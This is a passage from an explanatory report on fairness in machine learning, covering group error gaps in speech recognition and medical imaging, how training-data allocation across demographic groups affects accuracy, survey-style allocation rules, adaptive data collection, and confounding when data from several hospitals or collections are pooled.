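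Later measurements mostly show lower error rates but persistent gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four systems, at least two of which date from 2022, on speech from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was two percentage points for Amazon's system (9% against 7%) and zero for IBM's (21% for both groups).

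In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference of under 6 points is much smaller than the 16-point gap found in 2020, but the ratio is larger, at about three to one instead of just under two to one. The recordings differ too much to establish a trend, though the comparison shows why Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the difference and the ratio. The model with the smallest ratio between its worst and best groups performed badly for every group, and got about 42% of Black speakers' words wrong.

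Larger models do not reliably close these gaps. On Indian-accented English, OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 17.6% in its small version, 13.2% in its medium and 19.0% in its large. About half of the large version's errors were added words, many of them in repetitive loops. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites earlier work in which every size of Whisper also did worse on children's voices.

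A similar gap appears in systems that answer spoken questions directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two closed systems, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, with synthesised voices reading identical texts. Both systems answered about 94% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent, but 88% and 90% when it had a Mandarin accent.

Comparing error rates between groups needs care. According to Herron and colleagues, published studies disagree on whether speech recognition works better for women or for men. In Fair-Speech, the dataset that Ginjala and colleagues used for ethnicity, men had twice the error rate of women, but the men were far more likely to be African American. An analysis by sex alone therefore partly measures race, and the reverse can also happen. The number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings,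 because recordings of one person are not independent. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 35 speakers in each group under typical conditions.

### Experiments that change only the training mix

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training mix by training the same type of model repeatedly and changing only the allocation, the share of training examples that comes from each group. Audits of finished products cannot separate this effect from other differences between groups. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment with men's and women's chest X-rays, and other researchers cite their result as evidence that under-representation makes a model perform worse on a group.

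Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, ran a similar experiment on models that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. They drew images from a public archive in seven mixes, from all male to all female. Each training set had about 3,500 images, with ages balanced and half the lesions malignant. They drew each mix at random five times and used three training methods on each draw, for a total of 105 runs. The test set always had equal numbers of men and women.

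The ordinary training method did better on men whenever men were a clear majority, and the gap was substantial in the all-male and 95% male mixes. It did about equally well on both sexes when the mix was 50%, 75% or even 95% female. It did better on women only when the training set contained no men, and that gap was smaller. With about 175 images of men, a model therefore did about as well on men as on women, but with the same number of images of women it did worse on women. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to features specific to men, though they did not test this. Each sex got its best results from a model trained on that sex alone, so an even mix was the fairest choice but not the most accurate for either.

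Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because five draws per mix are too few. On two outside collections, all the models did worse and the pattern changed. On one of them, results for the two sexes stayed close together whatever the mix. Sies and colleagues (2022) had found no significant sex difference in a commercial skin cancer model, although most of its more than 150,000 training images came from men. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the contrast. That would fit the second version of the drug example, where a small share does little harm once the number of examples is large.

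The results for age were different. In 45 further runs, Raumanns and colleagues used training sets weighted towards younger patients, older patients or neither. In every case, the models did best on people aged 50 or under and worst on those over 80, even though the set weighted towards older patients contained about 820 images of people over 80 and the set weighted towards younger patients about 240. Wrinkles and changes in pigment may make lesions harder to read on older skin. This comparison is less well controlled than the one by sex, because the older-weighted set had only half as many images in total as the younger-weighted one. Still, other studies have also found gaps that balanced data do not remove. Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans from equal numbers of men and women, and it performed markedly better on women.

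Raising a group's share of the training data does not always improve performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples, a study of chest X-rays by Weng and colleagues (2023) and a study of outlining abdominal organs in medical images by Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2025). In both, performance on images of women sometimes stayed the same or fell as women's share of the training data rose. Experiments on chest X-rays have therefore produced opposite results for the same attribute, sex.

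### Why the mix matters for some attributes and not others

Alloula and colleagues compared many attributes within the same datasets to find out when allocation matters. They used chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, pictures of skin lesions, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and, as a controlled case, handwritten digits coloured red or green.

They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a second set of fixed size. For each attribute they made 11 versions of this second set, in which the share of examples from one of two groups ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran each version nine times, using three starting models and three random draws. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share rose, and averaged the slopes for the two groups. They also tried a power-law formula from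 earlier research, but its estimates were unstable. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases.

The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as its allocation rises from 0 to 100%. The table gives results from fine-tuning the whole model and includes a random split of each dataset for comparison.

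| Dataset | Attribute | Gain in accuracy from 0% to 100% allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 points |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 points |
| | Age | 0.9 points |
| | Sex | 0.4 points |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 points |
| | Random split | 0.0 points |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 points |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 points |
| | Sex | 5.8 points |
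| | Age | 4.9 points |
| | Random split | −1.0 points |
| Online comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 points |
| | Mentions race | 3.7 points |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 points |
| | Random split | 0.8 points |

Based on the random splits, about a point of this is noise for the skin lesions and the comments. Sex made a clear difference for skin lesions, as it did in the 105 runs, and almost none for chest X-rays, which agrees with Weng and colleagues. However, averaging the two groups' slopes would hide an asymmetry like the one Raumanns and colleagues found between men and women.

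None of three common explanations consistently fit the results. The first is that more data help groups that were rare in the original training set. Patients with support devices such as tubes or pacemakers made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data, yet in the runs that retrained only the model's last layer, changing their share of the data made no difference to accuracy. The second is that more data help the groups on which the model starts out worst, but some of those groups hardly improved. The third is that a group's share of the data matters when positive cases are much more common in one group than in the other, because changing the mix of groups then also changes the share of positive cases. This did not hold in general either.

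None of the three explanations held across all the datasets. For the online comments, sensitivity to allocation correlated strongly with both the model's initial accuracy on a group (0.93) and the imbalance in labels (0.95 in absolute value). For the X-rays, it correlated moderately with initial accuracy (0.52). None of the explanations worked for the skin lesions, where there were only ten groups to compare.

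Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer uses this list to choose an answer. If two groups with the same label get similar representations, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other. If their representations are far apart, the model needs examples from both groups.

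In the coloured-digit task, the model has to tell whether a digit is odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this, and red and green digits had nearly the same representations. A model fine-tuned only on red digits also did well on green ones. But learning that 1 and 3 are odd does not help to classify an 8. Representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of the two colours, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when its allocation fell. Both pairs of groups were equally common, equally accurate at the start and equally balanced between odd and even, so the three usual explanations would have predicted no difference between the pairs.

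### What the theorem guarantees

The paper also proves a limit on how much allocation can matter. It measures separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that never overlap. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model has to choose between two answers.
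- Its representations stay fixed, and only the last layer learns from the new data.
- The two training sets being compared differ only in their allocation, and both models face the same test population.
- Among test cases with the same label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε.

Then, for either group *a*:

|change in accuracy for *a*| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

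A model's last layer divides representations into a region it classifies as positive and a region it classifies as negative. A group's accuracy on positive cases is the share of those cases that falls in the positive region. If the groups' distributions are within ε of each other, that share differs from the share for everybody by at most ε, wherever the boundary lies. The same holds for negative cases. So in each of the two models, the group's accuracy on either kind of case is within ε of everybody's. Together these differences contribute at most 2ε to the bound, and the last term covers any change in everybody's accuracy between the two models.

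For example, if ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.2 points, the group's accuracy can change by at most 10.2 points. This guarantee is loose. In the runs that retrained only the last layer, the largest average slope was about 2 points, while the calculated limits for most attributes were between 0 and 25 points. The limits for the skin lesions were above 50 points because even random splits of that small dataset looked well separated.

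The theorem guarantees low sensitivity when separation is low, but high separation does not imply that allocation matters. The estimate of ε may also be too low, because Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. Two distributions can be similar on every individual number and still differ in how the numbers combine.

The stronger claim, that separation predicts sensitivity, rests on correlations, each based on 5 to 11 attributes. The correlations were significant in the runs that retrained only the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch, cases the theorem does not cover in the same way, the correlations ranged from a weak 0.33 to 0.93. To test for a causal link, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty for separating the groups. Separation fell by about 13%,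 and the average gain from allocation fell from one point to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a less accurate model might respond less to its data for other reasons. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

The study's design affects how widely its null results apply. At an allocation of 0%, a group was missing from the fine-tuning data, but the starting model had already learned from a random sample that included it. When the researchers trained models from scratch, so that an excluded group was absent altogether, the effects on the model's loss (the error score that training minimises) were about ten times as steep as with last-layer fine-tuning. Effects were also about twice as steep at allocations of 0–10% and 90–100% as over the whole range. The first few examples of a group therefore tend to matter more than later ones. Similarly, Zhioua and Binkytė found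 the largest distortions below 2%.

### Choosing what data to collect

The hypothesis is useful for deciding which attributes are worth balancing. Alloula and colleagues tried this on two foundation models for radiology, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

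The researchers first ran chest X-rays through each model without training it further, and measured how far apart its representations were for the two groups defined by each attribute. In both models, imaging attributes, such as view and scanner type, separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers therefore predicted that a developer with a limited budget should balance the imaging attributes first. To test this, they trained a new last layer on 16,000 images at each allocation. Balancing by view or scanner raised the average accuracy of the groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The correlation between separation and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.95. Adapting CheXagent by adjusting a small number of its internal parameters instead gave a similar result.

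A developer could do the first step before buying any new data, and it costs much less than training dozens of models. It needs some labelled examples from every group, with the attribute recorded, so it cannot assess people who are missing from the data. Small groups also tend to look more separated than they are, because chance differences inflate the measured distance. The study covers only tasks with two answers and attributes with two values. It kept the total amount of data fixed and changed each group's share, so it did not test what happens when developers simply add data.

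A model with low sensitivity to allocation can still perform worse for one group at every allocation, as the skin lesion models did for people over 80. In that case, more examples in the same proportions may not help, and the developers have to look for another cause, such as harder cases or worse images. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their results to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups. They also note that their categories were coarse. The X-ray model was insensitive to the mix of white and non-white patients, but it might still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group.

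## How many examples should come from each group?

Developers who can choose the mix of their training data need a rule for doing so. Survey statisticians have had one for about a century, but a survey usually estimates one average for the whole population, while a model has to give an answer for each person.

### Allocation in surveys

In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection, and the number of people from each group is left to chance. In a stratified sample, the statistician fixes those numbers beforehand. The usual starting point is proportional allocation, in which each group (or stratum) has the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Survey designers also oversample small groups so that they can report on them separately, and then use weights to correct the overall figure.

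Neyman's 1934 paper gives the best allocation for estimating one overall average. Each group's share of the sample should be proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, because large groups count for more in the average and varied groups take more people to measure accurately. If some groups cost more to reach, statisticians also divide by the square root of the cost per person, as *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* explains. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) also credits the statistician Tchuprov, who published the solution in 1923.

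In the earlier example, a disease affects 10% of group A, which is 90% of the population, and 30% of group B. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.46, so Neyman's rule gives B 14.5% of the sample.

| Allocation of 1,000 people | People from B | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 1.01 points | 4.6 points |
| Neyman | 145 | 1.00 points | 3.8 points |
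| Equal | 500 | 1.22 points | 2.0 points |

Neyman's rule barely improves the overall estimate here, but it noticeably improves the estimate for B. To estimate both groups' rates with equal precision, a statistician would ignore the groups' sizes and sample each in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, which gives B 70% of the sample.

The rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows before sampling. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) analyses designs that start with an equal-sized pilot in every group and then adjust the allocation as results come in. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, update their estimates after every observation before choosing which group to sample next.

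### A rule for model error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend this reasoning to trained models. They propose that a model's error on a group is roughly:

error ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

- m is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together.
- σ² sets how much error depends on the group's own examples. It serves as a measure of the group's difficulty.
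- τ² sets how much error depends on the total number of examples, whichever group they come from.
- p and q set how fast the error falls. If p is 1, doubling m halves the σ² term. If p is 0.5, doubling m cuts it by 29%.
- δ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, but p and q are the same for all. In the drug example, when the model learns a separate dose for each group, τ is zero and p is 1. The doses that patients in group B need have a standard deviation of 5 mg, so σ² is 25, and with 50 patients the squared error is 25/50, or 0.5, above the floor. At the other extreme, if groups are irrelevant to the task and the model treats them correctly, σ is zero and the mix of groups doesn't matter.

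To find the best mix, let γ be a group's share of the population. The model's overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by γ. With n fixed, the τ² and δ terms stay the same whatever the mix, so only the sum of γσ²/m^p over the groups is left to minimise. One more example from a group lowers that sum by about pγσ²/m^(p+1). At the best mix this gain must be equal for every group, because otherwise the developers could do better by swapping an example from one group for an example from another. So m^(p+1) must be proportional to γσ², which gives:

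allocation ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose p is 1, the groups are equally difficult, and B is 10% of the population. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.949 and 0.316, so B should supply 0.316/1.265, or 25% of the data. An extra example of B improves predictions for fewer people, but it improves them more because B has fewer examples to begin with. With 25% of the data from B, the part of the overall error that depends on the mix is 20% lower than with either 10% or 50%.

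If the two groups were equally variable, Neyman's rule would give B only 10% of the examples. In a survey estimate, chance errors in different groups can cancel, so a small group's error has very little effect on the total. But a model's mistakes about people in B do not cancel those it makes about people in A.

Differences in difficulty can change B's best share substantially. It rises to 40% if σ² is four times as large for B as for A, and falls to 10% if σ² is one ninth as large. The share also depends on the exponent p. With equal difficulty, it is 19% when p is 0.5 and 14% when p is 0.2.

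### How well the rule holds up

Rolf and colleagues tested how a group's share of the training data affects error, using five datasets of small photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census incomes. They kept the size of each training set fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and ran ten trials. Overall error hardly changed across the middle of the range and rose sharply only towards the ends, for example when less than 20% of the skin lesions came from people aged 55 or over. The error for each group could change much more.

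These results support the claim that a model needs some examples from every group even to do well on average, but they don't confirm the exact shares. The formula assumes the same exponent for every group, but the fitted exponents for p differed between groups and ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 across the datasets. Many of the estimates were also very uncertain. For reviews of fantasy books, for example, σ was estimated at 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

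This uncertainty also affects the recommended mix. In another experiment, the researchers fitted the curves to a pilot of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then used them to choose a new training set that would minimise the error of the worse-off genre. Averaged over ten pilots, this worked better than using either population shares or equal numbers, and it didn't raise the overall error. But the recommended share for one genre varied widely between pilots, from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000.

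Alloula and colleagues say their power-law fits were unstable because the samples were small and the groups behaved so differently. They advise against precise targets, such as 35% women and 65% men.

Much larger datasets may give steadier curves. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) fits a scaling law to language models trained on 2 to 16 languages, accounting for how the languages affect one another. This law predicted error more accurately than an earlier one, and its accuracy improved markedly once the training data exceeded 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Few developers of medical or demographic datasets have close to that much data.

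An approximate answer may be good enough, however. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a simplified mathematical model with four groups, such as water birds and land birds, each photographed against water or land. They calculated the accuracy that 117,649 training mixes would give on a test set with equal numbers from each group. A perfectly balanced mix gave 92.1%, and the best tenth, including some mixes that were far from balanced, gave 91.8% or more. The researchers also derived a formula for the small change in the mix that would raise accuracy fastest. For many starting mixes, this change does not lead straight towards balance. In experiments with images and text, it improved accuracy more than balancing did from some starting mixes.

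### Collecting data in batches

Developers who collect data over time can adjust the mix as they go. They can buy a small batch, see which group's results are improving fastest, and spend the next part of the budget on that group. *Slice Tuner* (2020) describes an early system of this kind, which estimates a learning curve for each group (its error at different amounts of data) and updates it as data arrive. The curves can be rough because the system only has to compare the groups.

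Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, state the problem in terms of a budget, a cost per example for each group, and a weight for how much the developers value good performance on that group. They tested their method on polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. About 78% of participants in the studies behind such scores have European ancestry and 2% have African ancestry. The simulation had a budget of 5,000 examples, each a pair of one person with the disease and one without, and it went as follows:

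1. Start with a pilot of 500 examples from each group.
2. Train a model for each group and measure how well it performs.
3. Estimate how fast each group is improving, by fitting a straight line through its last five measurements, or as many as there are.
4. Draw a random value from the range of plausible slopes, ruling out negative ones. This keeps one unlucky measurement from excluding a group for good.
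5. Multiply each group's slope by its weight, divide by its cost, and buy the next 100 examples from the group with the highest result.
6. Retrain, measure again and repeat until the budget runs out.

This procedure uses only the local slope of each curve, so it avoids the long-range predictions that varied so much between pilots. Cai and colleagues prove that it finds the best allocation if the slopes are exact, every group shows diminishing returns, and examples from one group don't change how fast another improves. In computer trials, it came close to the best allocation even when groups did affect one another.

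Performance here is the average benefit per person of offering treatment to those with a high predicted risk. Raising the training data from 500 to 5,000 examples increased the benefit from 1.69 to 2.31 for people of African descent, and from 0.16 to 0.45 for people of European descent. Matching the ancestry mix of the United States therefore gave up a large gain for the African group to get a modest one for the European group. Always collecting data from the group with the worse results did even worse. That strategy collected only European data, although the last of those examples barely improved the score. The adaptive method came close to the best possible results over a wide range of weights.

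The simulation does not show which ancestry group real studies should recruit, because Cai and colleagues deliberately chose genetic variants that were more common in the African group. Their scores therefore worked better for that group, whereas many real scores work worse for it.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, studied how to divide new training data among working conditions rather than groups of people, using both real robots and simulations. They trained the robots from human demonstrations recorded under different lighting, camera positions, table heights and other conditions. They then retrained each robot's control program on varying amounts of the existing data, fitted a power-law curve to the results, and collected the next batch in the conditions with the largest predicted gain. Across five simulated tasks, 100 further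 demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when they were divided equally among the conditions and 58.5% when they all came from the condition with the lowest success rate. With 20 further demonstrations, the rates were 54.9%, 48.1% and 50.8% respectively. The method needed a lot of measurement, with about 4,000 trials of each simulated program.

In both studies, directing data to the worst-performing group was less effective than directing it to where the data would help most.

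An adaptive method also has to beat a good simple design. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) examines a related problem, in which researchers pay people to rate a sample of a system's outputs. The conclusion about whether a method with a paid pilot helped changed when the method was compared with proportional sampling within strata instead of uniform sampling. The adaptive method also collected more ratings than its nominal budget allowed in about 48% of runs, which matters if the budget is a hard limit.

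### Matching the population or equalising performance

Developers who knew every curve exactly would still have to choose an objective. Suppose again that B is 10% of the population and four times as difficult as A (σ² is 40 for B and 10 for A), and that p is 1. The table shows the error, in percentage points, caused by having too few of each group's own examples in a training set of 1,000.

| Objective | Share from B | Error for A | Error for B | Average over the population |
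|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 10% | 1.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest average error | 40% | 1.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Equal error | 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Compared with the mix that has the lowest average error, equalising the errors halves B's error but triples A's.

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, reach a similar result for a simple classifier that compares one score with a threshold. Random noise blurs the true threshold, by a different amount in each group. The expected gap between the groups' error rates is:

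gap = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples from the two groups, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of their noise. The gap is zero when n₀/n₁ equals σ₀²/σ₁², so a group whose noise has twice the standard deviation needs four times as many examples. This ratio does not depend on population shares, so a dataset that matches the population would equalise the errors only by coincidence. If one group is noisy enough, no mix within the data-collection budget will equalise them.

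They also trained models on real records. One set of experiments used data from intensive care units to predict patients' recovery. Each training set had 2,000 records, and one group's share varied from 0% to 100%. When the researchers drew records directly from the whole collection, increasing a group's share improved its AUC or left it about the same. At some mix of older and younger patients, the AUC was equal for both groups. For ethnicity and gender, the same group had the higher AUC at every mix. In census data on incomes, the mix made little difference to any group except near 0% and 100%.

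Borza and colleagues conclude that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and that datasets chosen to equalise performance rarely matched the population. They measured fairness by gaps in AUC, which may partly explain this, since Zhioua and Binkytė found that those gaps hardly respond to the mix of groups even when other gaps do. But the income data gave similar results when fairness was measured by the true positive rate, the share of real positives that a model detects. Using a more complex model narrowed the gaps in the income data more than changing the mix did, and usually raised overall accuracy, perhaps because the simpler models could not capture the harder group's pattern. Collecting data through hospitals instead of drawing individual records could make results worse for every group, because choosing a hospital changes more than the demographic mix.

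The choice between these objectives is a value judgement, which developers using Cai and colleagues' framework express through the weight they give each group. Weighting groups by population size maximises the total benefit, such as the number of lives saved. With equal weights, a given improvement in a group's average counts the same whatever the group's size. Developers can also give extra weight to a group that earlier research neglected, whether or not the model performs worse on it.

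Developers who penalise inequality too heavily may choose a dataset that leaves every group worse off. Suppose one dataset would give three groups performance scores of 1, 1 and 1, and another would give them 2, 3 and 4. With a heavy enough penalty, developers would choose the first. They can avoid this by comparing the sums of the logarithms of the scores, because any improvement raises the sum, and a given improvement raises it most when it goes to the lowest-scoring group.

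Besides costing money, collecting more data from a group can expose its members to surveillance or bypass their consent, as Rolf and colleagues point out. Cai and colleagues add that some data, such as records of people's contact with the police, may be impossible to expand responsibly. They also advise regulators not to write a fixed sampling ratio into law, because the same ratio can affect performance very differently from one task to another.

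When overall error barely changes across the middle range of group shares, as in the five datasets that Rolf and colleagues tested, developers can include more examples from the worse-off group without raising average error much. In the table, increasing B's share from 40% to 50% lowers B's error by 2 points and raises average error by 0.1.

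## How should data from several sources be combined?

Developers usually have to take the examples that a hospital, school, website or archive can offer, although allocation rules assume they can get examples from any group they choose. Each source has its own mix of people, and one source rarely has enough data, so developers draw on several. A single hospital may see too few patients with a disease, or too few from a minority, and a model trained on its data may learn practices specific to that hospital. But the available sources may not supply the mix that developers want, and combining them can create a pattern that exists in none of them separately.

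### Can the sources supply the wanted mix?

Suppose one source is 10% women and another is 30%. If developers draw at random from both, the share of women in the combined dataset is a weighted average of the two. It therefore lies between 10% and 30%, and drawing more data won't bring it to 50%.

With three or more groups, a target mix may be impossible to reach even if each group's target share lies between its lowest and highest shares in the sources. Suppose one source is 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, and another is 20% A, 10% B and 70% C. One third lies within the range for all three groups, but no mixture contains a third of each, because A's share is 10 percentage points above B's in both sources and therefore in every mixture of them. The possible mixes form the convex hull of the sources, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

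Developers can check this with a short calculation if they know the make-up of each source, but often they don't. Niss, Sun and Tewari (2022), in *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms*, give the example of a company whose essay-marking software scored minority students lower than human specialists did. The company wanted more high-scoring essays by these students, but it did not know which schools could provide them, or whether any combination of schools could provide enough.

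Their solution is to sample a little at a time and keep a confidence interval for each source's share of the group in question. With two groups, one version works as follows:

1. Draw one example from each source.
2. Stop if one source's whole interval lies above the target and another's lies below it, because some mixture of the two will then hit the target. Stop also if every interval lies on the same side, because then no mixture will.
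3. Otherwise, find the side of the target on which it is less certain that any source lies. Draw the next example from the source whose interval reaches furthest to that side.
4. Update that source's interval and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the target is 50% and the intervals for two sources are 48–90% and 49–80%. At least one source is nearly certain to be above the target, but it is much less certain that either is below it. The next example therefore comes from the first source, because its interval extends down to 48%.

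With the interval formula that Niss and colleagues use, about 42 draws from the source with 10% women and 206 from the source with 30% would rule out a 50% target with 99% confidence, if the observed shares match the true ones. If the second source had 45% women, it would need about 4,500 draws, because the number rises steeply as a source's share approaches the target. Developers can reduce the number of draws by accepting a mix that is close to the target. In simulations with ten sources and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, sampling all sources equally always took the most draws. With three groups, the average number of draws was in the thousands, which may be more sampling than the answer justifies. *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Convex Hull Membership Problem* (Qiao and Tewari, 2023) later presented a method whose number of draws approaches the theoretical minimum as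 the required confidence rises.

The answer changes if developers can see each person's group before deciding whether to keep the record. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, describes a procedure called data distribution tailoring, in which developers query a source, keep a record if they still need more people from its group, and otherwise discard it. To collect 500 women and 500 men from the source with 30% women, they would go through about 1,667 records and discard about 667 men. From the source with 10% women, they would need about 5,000 records. Taking the women from one source and the men from the other would be quicker, but then the model could not separate differences between the sexes from differences between the sources.

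### How pooling creates a false pattern

The same problem can arise between source and label. Suppose hospitals A and B each send 1,000 scans, and a disease shows in 80% of A's scans and 20% of B's. A model that labels every scan from A "diseased" and every scan from B "healthy" is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 scans, or 80%. Its AUC on the pooled scans is also 0.8. But it misses the disease in all 200 scans from B that show it, and wrongly labels all 200 healthy scans from A as diseased. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

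Statisticians call this confounding of source with outcome. The hospital has become a shortcut, an attribute that predicts the label in the dataset but not reliably in the population. The shortcut would fail if a third hospital used the model or if hospital A began to see more healthy patients.

The remedy is to draw both outcomes from every source, in the same ratio. There are several ways to do this:

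| Approach | Diseased and healthy scans from A | Diseased and healthy scans from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 800 and 200 | 200 and 800 | 2,000 |
| Discard scans until both are 50% diseased | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 | 800 |
| Discard B's healthy scans until both are 80% diseased | 800 and 200 | 200 and 50 | 1,250 |
| Collect more until both are 50% diseased | 800 and 800 | 800 and 800 | 3,200 |

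Discarding scans until half of each hospital's come from ill patients loses 60% of the data. Discarding until 80% do loses less, but it leaves only 250 healthy scans, and a model trained on the result may call too many people ill. Collecting more scans to reach an even balance avoids discarding any, but each hospital would need 600 more examples of its rarer outcome. Since that outcome occurs in 20% of its patients, each would have to go through about 3,000 more scans.

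### Can a model tell where an example came from?

A model can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the source. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested whether a simple classifier could do this. After training on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections, the classifier correctly identified which collection a new image came from 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Differences in subject explained some of this, since some collections had more city streets and others more countryside. But when the test used only pictures of cars, from five collections, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for example, and another had many racing cars.

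These differences also affected ordinary tasks. Models trained to recognise cars had an average precision (a score for ranking pictures with cars above those without) of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Later collections were far larger and more varied, but they were easier to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a neural network on a million images from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three parts and trained the network to tell them apart, it did no better than chance on new images. Its success on the three web collections therefore depended on real differences between them.

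Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He blurred, recoloured or shrank the images, and accuracy was still 68–81%, so they concluded that the network used more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the network mostly detects each image's original size from marks left when software resizes every picture to the same dimensions. When they gave three trained networks computer-generated textures with no subject, the networks assigned 75–83% of the small textures to DataComp, where small images are common. Shrinking every real image to the same low resolution and then enlarging it reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

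They then grouped the images by content, without telling the software which collection each came from. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. This figure probably understates the differences in content, because two collections can differ without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same content features identified the correct collection 67% of the time, though it may have used leftover traces of image size.

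When developers pool data, differences in content and technical differences are both risks, because a model can use either a racing car or a mark left by resizing as a shortcut. Processing can remove some technical traces, but correcting differences in content requires different examples.

Medical images also contain strong signs of their source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which of four chest X-ray collections an image came from. Given only the central 8 by 8 pixels, the networks were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease also learned representations that separated images by hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training data.

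### When an added source does harm

Compton and colleagues used the same four collections to test whether adding data from a second hospital improves a model. For each of nine labels and every ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a model trained on one hospital's data with a model trained on data from both, which made 108 comparisons. They tested each model on diseased and healthy patients from both hospitals and recorded its accuracy on whichever of these four groups it classified least accurately. The added data came from one of the test hospitals, so the test design favoured pooling.

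| Training data from two hospitals | Comparisons in which the worst group did worse than with one hospital |
|---|---|
| All the data | 43% |
| Reduced to the size of the single-hospital set | 51% |
| Balanced, so disease was equally common in both | 27% |
| Balanced, and the same size as the single-hospital set | 16% |

The hospitals differed greatly in how common each disease was. Fluid in the lungs (oedema), for example, appeared in 26% of images in one collection and 1.2% in another. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where pooling did harm, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. This is good evidence that the models were using the hospital as a shortcut, but that may not explain every loss. Adding a hospital with few cases can also make a model less likely to predict disease in any patient, which lowers its accuracy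 on diseased patients.

Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped the models detect an enlarged heart, but it often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on which hospital the data came from when the signs of disease are faint.

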